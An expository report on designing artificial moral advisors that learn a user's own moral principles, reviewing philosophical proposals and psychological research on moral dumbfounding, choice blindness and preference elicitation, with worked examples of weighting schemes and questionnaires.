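# Finding Out a Person's Own Moral Principles by Questionnaire and Turning Them into Rules for Machine Advice

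## What the system is asked to do

An artificial moral advisor is software that tells a user which of several options best fits moral criteria the user has supplied. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) explains the idea with a restaurant search. A phone app can already find places that are close, cheap and decent. It takes in information about the city, models it as a map, picks out the places that meet the user's requirements and displays them. The same process can work with moral criteria. If the user also cares about animals, the app can ask whether any ethical criterion should count, offer a range of them (animal welfare, fair trade food and so on), record the answer and use it in future recommendations.

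The argument for building such software is that people often fail to meet their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin go. Diners who mean to eat ethically are influenced by a restaurant's name or the colour of its sign. These people lack information and the time to gather it, and software can gather it for them.

The restaurant is an easy case because the user can name the criterion. When deciding whether to report a colleague who pads his expense claims, the same person may think of no criterion, or of four that conflict. To help with that decision, an advisor needs to know the principles this person judges by. Elicitation is any procedure for drawing out what someone values or judges right, by questions, cases or conversation.

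### Two ways of asking

Giubilini and Savulescu describe two procedures in a single paragraph without showing where one ends and the other begins. In the first, the program asks which criteria the user wants to apply on a specific occasion. In the second, it asks what the user considers morally appropriate in various circumstances, stores the answers, and derives from them a set of moral rules for that person to guide later advice. They include the questions about circumstances for the many people who hold no conscious moral theory.

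If a user picks "animal welfare" from a menu, the program only has to record the choice, but if the user judges cases, the program has to infer a principle the user never stated. Suppose a woman says that it is fine to tell a host the dinner was lovely, fine to lie to a friend about a surprise party, and wrong to tell a buyer that a faulty car has no faults. Her answers fit the rule "lying is wrong when it leaves the other person worse off", but they also fit "lying is wrong when the liar makes money by it". Now suppose a man praises a friend's hopeless business plan to spare his feelings. His lie is wrong under the first rule, because the friend ends up worse off, but not under the second, because the man earns nothing. The program has no basis for choosing between the two rules until it asks about a case like this.

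Giubilini and Savulescu say little about how a program would bridge this gap. They reuse the restaurant example, with its menu of criteria, which is the procedure for a single occasion except that the program remembers the answer. For a working model, they refer the reader to an earlier machine-learning advisor. Remembering the answer also creates a risk, because the program records one evening's choice as "my moral principle", and a person who chose fair trade food for one dinner may not have meant it as a standing commitment.

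### From weighted values to an interview

The proposal grew out of a slightly earlier one by Savulescu and Maslen (2015). *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* describes a system that would monitor the conditions affecting a person's moral decisions, point out biases, and advise on the right course of action by that person's own values. Savulescu and Maslen were answering a common objection to "moral enhancement", the project of making people behave better by technical means. The objection is that nobody can say what would count as better, because people don't agree on what right action is. Since the system would advise each user by that user's own values, it would not need such agreement.

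Savulescu and Maslen proposed learning the user's values through a form, in a description that Klincewicz (2016) quotes at length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*. The user gives each value on a list a weight between 0 and 1. They suggest starting with nine values: the autonomy of others, helping others, not harming others, justice, legality, environmental protection, family and other close relationships, keeping commitments, and maximising net utility (making sure that overall benefits outweigh overall costs). The system then computes how far each option in a decision upholds or compromises each value, on a scale from 1 to −1, and multiplies the result by the user's weight for that value.

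Savulescu and Maslen's sample user gives 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to legality and 0 to the environment. Put this user behind the counter of a pharmacy on a Saturday evening, facing a regular customer whose prescription for heart medicine ran out the day before. The natural way to combine the numbers is to multiply and add. With invented scores for the two options, the sum looks like this:

| Option | Not harming others (weight 1) | Legality (weight 0.5) | Total |
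|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the medicine | −0.8 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Supply the medicine | 0.6 | −1 | 0.1 |

The system advises supplying it. If *w* is the weight of legality, refusing scores −0.8 + *w* and supplying scores 0.6 − *w*, so the scores are equal at *w* = 0.7. A pharmacist who typed 0.65 and one who typed 0.75 would get opposite advice, although few people could say which of those numbers describes them.

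The scores matter as much as the weights, but the system sets them, so the user has no say in a good part of the moral judgment. For example, if the system judges that refusal does little harm because another pharmacy is open nearby, it might score the harm at −0.2 instead of the table's −0.8. Refusing then comes out at 0.3 and wins, even though the weights haven't changed.

Klincewicz adds that the system could correct its settings based on what the user does. If someone repeatedly put legality before fairness, the system would give legality more weight relative to fairness. This conflicts with the reason for having an advisor. If people often act against their own standards, a system that learns from their conduct will treat their lapses as part of those standards.

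Two years later Giubilini and Savulescu kept the aim of giving advice based on the user's own values and added the questions about circumstances, from which the system would produce rules. They also suggested ready-made versions. A person who wants to be a good Catholic, but does not know which principles apply in which situations, could use an advisor set up by a Catholic moral expert. Such a version needs almost no elicitation, since the user only has to name the tradition.

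### Advice of the form "if these are your principles"

Giubilini and Savulescu model their advisor on the ideal observer from a 1952 paper by the philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth argued that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. It has no personal stake and no passions, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being.

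Like Firth's observer, the artificial advisor has no stake in the matter and no passions, and it is consistent, giving the same advice whenever the criteria and relevant facts are the same. But it cannot be omniscient, so it has to select which facts to gather, and this requires a standard of what is morally relevant. Firth could not build such a standard into his observer without assuming an answer to the question he was asking. Giubilini and Savulescu take the standard from the user. If the user cares about animals, the advisor looks up how a restaurant's suppliers keep their livestock, and if the user cares about social justice, it looks up what the restaurant pays its staff.

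Their advisor is therefore relative to its user, unlike Firth's observer. Its advice that "you ought to do *x*" is short for "if *these* are your principles, then you ought to do *x*". This does not imply that all moral principles are equally good. Giubilini and Savulescu reject ethical relativism, and they would add "moral filters", fixed limits on the principles the system accepts. But the advice does depend heavily on eliciting the user's principles correctly. If the system has them wrong, the conditional can still be true, but it gives the user no reason to do *x*. Applying the wrong rules consistently does not solve this problem.

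Klincewicz doubts that advice of this kind can improve anyone. He imagines John, a racist who sees a police officer abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. John gives justice and benevolence the highest possible weight, so the system advises him to report the officer. He ignores the advice because, although he cares a great deal about justice, he does not think Chinese people count. Klincewicz would prefer a system that challenges its user with arguments from established moral theories. Giubilini and Savulescu's partial reply is that surprising advice can lead users to reconsider the principles behind it, and that the software could suggest other values.

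I would not expect that to move John, and the case has a further twist. -

The weight of 1 he gave to justice did not fully describe his principles, and his answers to questions about cases would have shown where his concern for justice stops. The advisor would then have had a more accurate record of his principles and, unless a filter prevented it, given him worse advice. Klincewicz's objection counts against the claim that such an advisor makes people morally better, but not against the weaker claim that someone with decent standards can benefit from help in living up to them.

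### Values, rules and theories

A value is something a person considers important, such as honesty, and it gives a direction without settling what to do in a particular situation. A principle is a statement that covers many cases, such as "do not mislead people who rely on you". A rule, in this report, is narrower and applies to one type of situation, for example "if a friend shows me a job application before sending it, I say what is wrong with it". An advisor that works from cases produces personal moral rules of this kind and stores them in a moral profile with the user's criteria and weights.

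The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) describes moral theorising as the attempt to give a systematic account of morality, and contrasts it with common-sense morality, the judgments and principles people have before they theorise. For example, the view that white lies are fine but fraud is not belongs to common-sense morality. A person who explains both judgments by saying that acts are right when they produce the most happiness has a moral theory, utilitarianism.

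Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, which judges choices by their results. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and a food bank then asks for volunteers on the same day. A consequentialist compares the overall results of each choice, including the friend's disappointment, and picks the one with the better results. Deontology judges choices by other criteria, usually whether they conform to a moral norm. A deontologist may help the friend because they promised to, even if volunteering at the food bank would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, in the most familiar versions, no amount of good can justify certain choices.

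This difference creates a problem for Savulescu and Maslen's list, which includes "maximising net utility" as one of nine values. For a utilitarian, maximising net utility is the whole of morality and already includes helping others. A user who gives full weight to both therefore counts the same benefit twice.

Many people would ordinarily keep the promise to the friend but break it if a neighbour's house were flooding. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) called this kind of obligation a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty in the same situation overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five basic ones: keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning favours, promoting the general good, and not harming others. Ross thought promises usually carry more weight than the general good, so only a substantial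 benefit excuses breaking one. Even when overridden, the promise still counts as a reason against going to the neighbour.

Ross denied that anyone deduces the right act from such principles, even though they look much like a table of weights. If he was right, fixed weights will capture only part of how a person decides. He also suspected that most errors in moral thinking concern middle-level rules rather than fundamental principles, which is a reason to take particular care in checking the rules an advisor derives.

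Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments of cases until they fit each other. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of a user who wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way. The advisor recommends giving half of the user's income to charity, which the user finds far too much. The user might come to accept a duty to give a substantial share, and decide to give a third. Adjustments like this, within one moral outlook, lead to a narrow equilibrium. If the shock leads the user to weigh utilitarianism against quite different views, the resulting equilibrium is wide.

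The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes judgments, which are the views a person actually holds, from principles, which are candidate representations of that person's outlook. Each rule derived for the advisor is a candidate in this sense, and the user may find that it misdescribes them.

### Ask, derive, check, advise

The system's work has four steps. First, it asks the user for values, judgments of cases, or both. Second, it derives rules or weights from the answers. Third, it checks them by showing them to the user or by predicting the user's verdict on a case it has not learned from. Fourth, it advises the user by working out which rules apply to a new situation and what they recommend. In the example of the three lies, the system asks the woman for her three verdicts, derives two rival rules from them, and checks the rules by asking her about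 the business plan. Until she answers, it has little basis for advising her about a fourth lie.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) similarly divides the related problem of aligning an AI model with human values into three steps: eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target for training, and training the model. A personal advisor has to reconcile only one person's answers with each other.

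Language models have changed what is practical at every step. Giubilini and Savulescu's paper, accepted in March 2016, gave phone apps and IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, as its examples of existing technology. A language model can now hold the interview in ordinary conversation, read a situation the user describes, and write rules in plain words. Researchers have begun to use these abilities. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an advisor made of several language models and treats the ideal-observer proposal as the founding design. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* argues for models personalised to one user. It criticises the older proposals for starting from a given set of values, since people's values often change and people often do not recognise the ones they hold.

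## What there is to find in someone who has no moral theory

Giubilini and Savulescu observe that few people think of themselves as utilitarians or Kantians, and that some would not know what the words mean. (A Kantian follows Immanuel Kant, who held that right acts follow rules everyone could adopt.) Such people would find it hard to give an advisor precise instructions. But the two philosophers are certain that people differ in their moral approaches and values even when they cannot put them into words.

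They give no evidence for these differences, but other studies do. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 53 undergraduates whether breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone, or wrong even when it harms nobody. About 42 per cent chose the stricter view. Differences between societies can be larger. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes an experiment in which indigenous iTaukei Fijians judged accidental harm more severely than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did, so what the person meant to do mattered less to them.

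Two people can answer differently because they hold different principles or because they formed their answers differently at the time. Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), illustrates the difference with a joke from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

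On the discovery view, a person already judges by principles, and a good questionnaire uncovers them. On the construction view, the person forms the answer while responding. Particularism, a third view from philosophy, holds that people can judge cases well without any finite set of rules behind their judgments. If so, a program might fail to derive such rules because there are none to find.

### Principles people use but cannot state

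The discovery view is most plausible when it claims only that people judge by intermediate rules such as "breaking promises is wrong", whether or not they can state them, and not that everyone has a hidden theory. Royzman and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan for the idea that ordinary people give most of their reasons at this level. They also asked the students who called norm-breaking inherently wrong to give a further reason, and about 71 per cent of the reasons given appealed to bad consequences for people in general. A student who sounds like a deontologist may therefore hold the rule on consequentialist grounds. A program advising this student about an ordinary promise needs the rule but often does not need the student's grounds for it.

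People can also follow a rule they are unable to state. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", although few could explain why, and a linguist can recover the rule from what they say. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, looked for something similar in ethics. They gave people pairs of scenarios built to differ in one respect, and asked them to justify their different verdicts. The scenarios tested three principles:

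- Harm caused by an action is worse than harm caused by failing to act.
- Harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
- Harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it.

People's judgments followed all three principles (action, contact and intention), but their justifications generally appealed only to action and contact. For example, someone might condemn a pilot for bombing civilians to frighten their government, but be less severe on a pilot who bombs an arms factory knowing that as many civilians will die. The intention principle explains the difference, but this person may be unable to name it.

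That is a good argument for asking about cases. A questionnaire that only asked people to state their principles would probably miss the one about intention. But Cushman and colleagues found these principles by pooling many people's answers, while an advisor has to work out a person's principles from that person's answers alone.

### Judgments that outlast their reasons

Some psychologists draw a less encouraging conclusion from people's inability to explain themselves. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described "moral dumbfounding", which is stubbornly maintaining a moral judgment without having reasons for it. They interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia for the study, which they never published in a journal. In its best-known story, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel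 closer afterwards.

An interviewer played devil's advocate, reminding students who objected that nobody had come to harm. Royzman and colleagues report that 20 per cent of the students accepted the siblings' behaviour at the start and 32 per cent at the end. Many eventually said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt concluded that the judgment comes from a quick feeling and that people look for reasons afterwards. If he was right, a program that asks for reasons will collect justifications that played no part in the judgment.

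Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students did not believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. Keeping the secret scored 83 on average, but the claim that the relationship would not suffer scored 25, and the claim that the siblings and those close to them would suffer no bad consequences scored 20.

They then ran a version of the interview with 28 students. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the story's assurance that nothing bad would follow. Ten had also appealed to a moral norm, for example that incest is wrong in itself, and the absence of harm does not rebut that reason. Seven of those ten still said they had no strong reason. The interviewers pointed out such inconsistencies to 17 students,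 who all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to drop them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

In a final study, Royzman and colleagues used a stricter count. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks and looked for those who believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that harmless acts are not wrong. Only 14 students held both beliefs, and four of them had condemned the siblings. After interviews with those four, only one still condemned the siblings and could not resolve the contradiction.

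In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply that agreeing with a reason does not show that the reason produced the judgment. They imagine Pat, who turns down a swim because it is too much effort. His friend John then remembers that a surfing competition will have filled the beach, and Pat says "exactly!" The crowd supports Pat's decision but did not cause it. McHugh and colleagues therefore counted a principle as someone's reason only if the person both endorsed it and had offered it in their own words.

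In the first study, 20 of 110 people chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Royzman's criteria excluded all 20, but the new criteria kept eight of them. By Royzman's criteria, 12 of the 22 people who said there was nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had endorsed a principle that should have led them to condemn it. A program that relied on those endorsements would have predicted the wrong verdict for these 12 people.

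McHugh and colleagues tested whether people apply a principle about harm consistently. They asked 111 people about the siblings, about boxing and contact sports, and about any activity that could harm the two people taking part. Only one person applied the principle consistently. When they repeated the study with 502 people, 88 could not think of a reason for condemning the siblings. Royzman's criteria left only nine of those 88. McHugh and colleagues instead excluded people only for principles they had also put in their own words and, in the case of harm, applied consistently, which left 69.

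The consistency test is hard to pass. Someone can accept boxing and condemn incest because they think agreeing to be punched in a ring differs from risking damage to a family. Ross's duty not to harm would also allow this, since other considerations could outweigh it in the ring. McHugh and colleagues have ruled out, for nearly everyone they asked, a single rule against any activity that might hurt the participants, but they leave room for narrower principles about harm. In their questionnaire, they also told people that the siblings' behaviour had harmed no one, then immediately asked how it could be wrong. This kept some of the pressure Royzman had identified, although no interviewer was in the room.

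Other studies have also found dumbfounding. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, found rates of 20 and 16 per cent in two computer-based studies. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues tested Chinese, Indian and mainly Middle Eastern and North African samples, usually with four stories each. Half of the 42 Chinese students who read all four gave at least one dumbfounded answer, as did 49 per cent of the 181 Indian participants and 39 per cent of the 253 people in the third sample.

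The rates for single stories are more useful to a designer, since some of these stories resemble the decisions people bring to an advisor. In the Indian sample, 11 per cent were dumbfounded about a man who steals a drug to save his wife. In the mixed sample, 9 per cent were dumbfounded about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week. The figure was below 40 per cent for every story. People may also give more reasons when they are not distracted, since McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, linked distraction to fewer reasons. A designer should expect most users to give a reason for most verdicts, and the program should keep the verdict when they can't.

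### Answers put together while answering

The argument that people construct their preferences when asked about them starts with research on money. Slovic reviews studies in which two equivalent ways of asking about the same options produced opposite rankings. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Of the people who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent then put a higher selling price on the riskier one. Slovic attributes this to people focusing on the amounts of money when they name a price and on the chances of winning when they choose.

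The same thing happens when lives are at stake. Slovic describes a study in which people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by those values, only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

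An invented example shows how this affects a moral profile. Suppose programme X prevents 100 deaths for $55 million and programme Y prevents 30 for $12 million. A user who chooses X is willing to pay $43 million more to prevent 70 more deaths, so a life is worth at least $614,000 to this user. Now the program hides the cost of X, and the user has to give the cost that would make X and Y equally good. The user says $40 million, which is $28 million more than Y, or $400,000 per life. The program now has two incompatible weights for the same value because it changed the question.

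The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the finding of such reversals, but reproduced it. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A moral questionnaire could repeat questions and give feedback, but it is hard to see how it could penalize inconsistency.

People who construct an answer when asked can still start from values they already hold. Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation* (1991) describes a range. At one end, people have a ready answer to every question, and at the other they have only a few basic values and must work out what those imply for anything unfamiliar. A user near the second end may be firmly committed to honesty but, until the program asks, have no view on whether a reference for a former employee should mention his drinking.

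Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a park a questionnaire about their moral opinions, attached to a clipboard. About half rated general moral principles from 1 to 9. The others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings did not move, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

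The experimenters then asked the participants to read out and explain three of their ratings, two of which the trick had reversed. Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversals of general principles and 50 per cent of those on current issues, either immediately or when the experimenters later explained the trick. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53 per cent argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were defending.

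People missed reversals even of opinions they held strongly. The undetected reversals moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, and 31 per cent of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals than anyone else. Earlier experiments had found the same "choice blindness" with jam and tea, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists other experiments on faces and political preferences.

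Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the participants had no real attitudes, since that would mean half of Sweden had no view on the most visible moral issues of the day. Some of their results support this caution. People noticed a reversal more often when they had given a stronger rating, and politically active people were better at noticing changes to statements about current issues. Ratings made up entirely on the spot should not show that pattern. Some participants may have trusted the sheet of paper, especially when only one word had changed in a long sentence. And a person who defends a view for a minute, believing they have already expressed it, may not go on to judge new cases by it, a possibility the experimenters did not test.

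The result matters most when an advice program reads a stored answer back to the user. If the program recorded the answer wrongly, many users will accept the wrong answer and explain why they hold it, and a fluent explanation will look like confirmation.

The order of questions also affects the answers. In the studies that mentioned boxing, McHugh and colleagues asked people to judge "two people who engage in an activity" that could harm either of them. People condemned this more when the question came first than when they had already considered boxing or contact sports. The effect appeared again in the sample of 502. The earlier examples seem to have been a useful reminder, because rugby is a good counterexample to a general rule against risky activities. This is a reason for a designer to put examples before general questions.

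Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which professional philosophers and other people judged moral scenarios, including cases that contrasted killing someone as a means with killing someone as a side effect. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, although by then they had all seen the same scenarios and had no new information to justify the difference. Knowing moral theories did not protect them from these effects, so a user with a conscious moral theory may need the same care as one without.

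If people construct their answers, the designer's job changes from uncovering values to helping people build them. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic discuss surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature, and advise designers to see themselves as architects instead of archaeologists. Such a designer sets out the considerations and asks about each one, to help people reach a value they can defend.

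This raises a problem for an advisor whose appeal is that it uses the person's own principles. If the program helped to form those principles, it is not a neutral measuring instrument, and it is unclear in what sense the principles are the user's own. Slovic reports a similar worry from the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who explain treatments to patients. A doctor who frames the options is already shaping what the patient wants, and MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. Slovic answers that quite different justifications can be legitimate if people have derived them thoughtfully. That seems right for an advisor too, provided the user can see the alternatives and reject the program's wording.

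### Judgment without a finite list of rules

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, denies that moral thought depends on principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he argues that a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it is no longer a reason if you discover that they stole the book from a library.

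This goes further than Ross, who thought a promise still counts even when something more important overrides it. If Dancy is right, a criterion can't be represented by a fixed weight, because in some cases the weight should be zero or negative.

Ross's defenders can answer that the example misdescribes the reason. The duty is to respect the claim of whoever has a right to the book, not to return it to whoever lent it, and this duty applies in both cases. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), argue that even if reasons vary with context, a principle can include the context, such as "return what you borrow, unless the lender had no right to it". Dancy can reply that the list of exceptions may never end. Brad Hooker has raised the more practical objection that we would find it hard to trust people committed to no principles, since we could not tell what they would do.

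Even if Dancy is right, the consequences for a questionnaire are limited. His claim is about what makes acts right, whereas the program is meant to identify what one person will judge right. A person could judge by crude rules even if the moral truth follows none, and there would then be rules for the program to find, though Dancy would think them poor ones.

McHugh et al. (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose that judging an act wrong means putting it in a category, by the same process people use to categorise anything else. In their example, your colleague Sam starts repeating something another colleague said in confidence. You feel uncomfortable, change the subject and decide to be careful about what you tell Sam. You have treated what Sam did as wrong without stating any rule, and after enough similar episodes the response becomes automatic. On this account, people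 are most likely to be dumbfounded (unable to give reasons for their judgment) about taboos, because they have often seen others condemn such acts but rarely heard anyone discuss why. The account also allows people to learn an explicit rule and practise it until it becomes automatic, so it does not imply that there are no rules to find.

A designer persuaded by particularism would store the user's judged cases and advise by comparing each new situation with them. That avoids writing down a rule the user doesn't hold, but the program still has to decide which cases are alike. Take the woman from the previous section, who judged three lies and has yet to judge the praise for a friend's hopeless business plan. With three features, the comparison looks like this:

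| Case | Spares feelings | Listener ends up worse off | Liar profits | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's dinner | Yes | No | No | Fine |
| Surprise party | No | No | No | Fine |
| Faulty car | No | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Business plan | Yes | Yes | No | ? |

If every feature counts equally, the business plan differs from the dinner in one respect and from each of the others in two. The dinner is the closest case, so the program advises that the lie is fine. If the listener's loss counts three times as much as the other features, the distances become 3 for the dinner, 4 for the party and 2 for the car. The car is now the closest case, so the program advises that the lie is wrong. The heavier weight has the same effect as the rule "lying is wrong when it leaves the other person worse off", so the program still contains a moral principle, but the user is unlikely to see it there.

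Storing a case still makes sense when a user is sure of the verdict but rejects every rule that would explain it. The program can then apply that verdict to closely similar situations and tell the user that it has no rule for others.

### How much is left to discover

None of these experiments refutes the modest form of the discovery view. To refute it, researchers would have to show that a person's verdicts on new cases have no stable connection with their verdicts on earlier ones. Dumbfounding experiments test whether people can give reasons, and Cushman and colleagues showed that judgments can follow a principle people do not mention. The clipboard trick tested whether people recognise their own ratings of general statements and current issues, and participants caught nearly half of the reversals.

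The evidence narrows what a program can hope to find. Someone may endorse a principle when a program offers it but make little use of it when judging cases, like the 12 people who endorsed a principle and then ignored it. Very broad principles are poor candidates because so few people apply them consistently. When two considerations are nearly balanced, the wording or order of the questions can decide the answer, so there is no single weight for a program to find. Clear verdicts on ordinary cases are the most promising material, although whether they last for weeks is a separate question.

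A program can make different assumptions about different answers. Suppose the pharmacist from the earlier example gives legality a weight of 0.75. The program then describes the regular customer whose heart medicine has run out, and the pharmacist says she would supply it. With the scores from that example, supplying the medicine scores highest only if legality weighs less than 0.7, so her two answers conflict.

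On the discovery view, one of the answers is a mistake, and the program should ask about more cases to find out which. If her verdicts on other prescriptions all imply a weight of about 0.6, the 0.75 was probably a poor description of how she judges. If they fall on both sides of 0.7 and change with the wording, there may be no settled weight to find. The program should then show her the conflict and let her decide how much the law should count when a patient needs medicine, or adopt a ready-made principle if she prefers. Her profile should record the result as a decision she made that day. If she insists on supplying the heart medicine but accepts no general rule about it, the program can store that one case and ask her again when the next customer's situation is different.

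## Asking people to name or rate their principles

The quickest way to fill a moral profile is to ask the user what belongs in it. A program can show a menu of criteria, offer a complete set of principles under a familiar name, or give the user a value questionnaire, which turns ratings of general statements into scores on a fixed list of values. Each method takes minutes, and the program does not have to infer a rule from the user's judgments of particular cases. But people readily endorse general principles that have little effect on their judgments.

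### Picking, ranking and dividing points

Giubilini and Savulescu mention an existing app that works with a single criterion. The Humane Eating Project in the United States developed it to find restaurants that serve vegan dishes, vegetarian dishes or humanely raised meat. Anyone who opens the app has already chosen that criterion, whereas a general advisor has to offer many criteria and let the user tick them, rank them or divide points among them.

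Ticking boxes gives the program the least information. A user shown boxes for animal welfare, fair trade, staff pay, packaging waste and local produce has little reason to leave any empty, since all five are good things and ticking one doesn't mean giving up another. The program then looks for a restaurant that meets all five. If it finds none, it has to drop some, in an order the user never chose. A designer can check for this problem by swapping two users' profiles. If the advice hardly changes, the ticks carry almost no information about either person.

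A menu also suggests answers. Someone who has never thought about a restaurant's packaging may tick it because it is listed, and may forget to say that waiters should keep their tips because that isn't listed. Giubilini and Savulescu see such suggestions as a benefit, since they could help a person develop morally. They may be right, but a criterion the user first saw ten seconds ago doesn't yet show how she judges. The program can ask an open question before it shows the menu and mark the criteria she named unprompted. It can also show different lists to different users to check whether packaging matters only to those who saw it listed, which would mean that the menu is producing the answer.

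Ranking prevents the user from endorsing everything equally, but a ranking leaves out how far apart the criteria are. Suppose a user puts animal welfare first and staff pay second, and the program has scored two restaurants from 0 to 100 on each:

| Restaurant | Animal welfare | Staff pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 80 |

The same user ranking can lead the program to recommend either A or B, depending on how it uses the ranks. If the top criterion always decides, the program recommends A, which scores two points higher than B for animals but pays its staff very badly. If the program turns the ranks into weights of two thirds and one third, A scores 58 and B scores 80, so it recommends B.

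Dividing 100 points does not solve this unless the user knows how much the options differ on each criterion, because otherwise her points have no definite meaning. Suppose she gives 60 points to animal welfare and 40 to staff pay. With the original scores, B wins by 80 to 53. But many programs would first rescale the scores on each criterion so that the best option on the list gets full marks and the worst gets nothing. Restaurant A then gets all 60 points for its tiny advantage on animal welfare, B gets 40 for its large advantage on pay, and A wins. When the user said that animal welfare matters more than pay, she probably wasn't thinking of any particular difference in either.

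Decision analysts deal with this by asking about specific improvements, a method they call swing weighting. The program describes a restaurant that uses eggs from caged hens and pays the legal minimum, then asks whether the user would first switch to free-range eggs or raise pay to a living wage. If she would raise pay first, pay gets the larger weight for that range of differences, whatever she said about animal welfare in general. The question takes longer to answer and is close to asking her to judge a case.

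### Choosing a whole set of principles

A user who chooses a ready-made version, such as Giubilini and Savulescu's Catholic advisor, does not have to set any weights. Giubilini and Savulescu also imagine a utilitarian version. A strict utilitarian's advisor would go by expected utility alone, adding up the good and bad results of each option in proportion to how likely they are. Other people's advisors would balance expected utility against further criteria, such as religious ones.

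Choosing a version by tradition suits a user who wants to defer to that tradition. If a woman's principle is to do what the Church teaches, her disagreement with the profile about a case does not show that the profile is wrong, because she wants the advisor to correct her. But if she picks the Catholic version and uses contraception, the program cannot determine from the label whether she regards this as a lapse or rejects the teaching and still considers herself a good Catholic. If she keeps rejecting advice on one subject while following the rest, the program should ask her what the disagreement means.

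Few people are committed to a philosophical theory. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett, Savulescu and colleagues (2017) developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure how far ordinary people lean towards utilitarianism. They decided against asking people whether they endorse the theory, because promoting everyone's happiness sounds attractive in the abstract. Many people reject it as the only test of right action once they see that it can require large personal sacrifices or killing an innocent person.

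The scale has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five of them measure "impartial beneficence", the view that we should promote everyone's good equally, even at great personal sacrifice. One of these is that "it is morally wrong to keep money that one doesn't really need" if the money could provide effective help to others. The other four measure "instrumental harm", a willingness to harm some people for the greater good. One of these is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would produce information needed to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

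*The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) explains that researchers can combine all nine answers into one total or score beneficence and harm separately. Using the total would be a mistake for an advisor, because people with the same total can hold very different principles. Suppose Anna gives 6 to each of the five statements about beneficence and 2 to each of the four about harm. Her ratings add up to 38, an average of 4.2. Ben gives 6 to each statement about harm, and his ratings for beneficence add up to 14, so his total and average are the same as Anna's. But Anna might donate a kidney to a stranger and would refuse to torture anyone, while Ben would refuse to donate a kidney and would allow torture.

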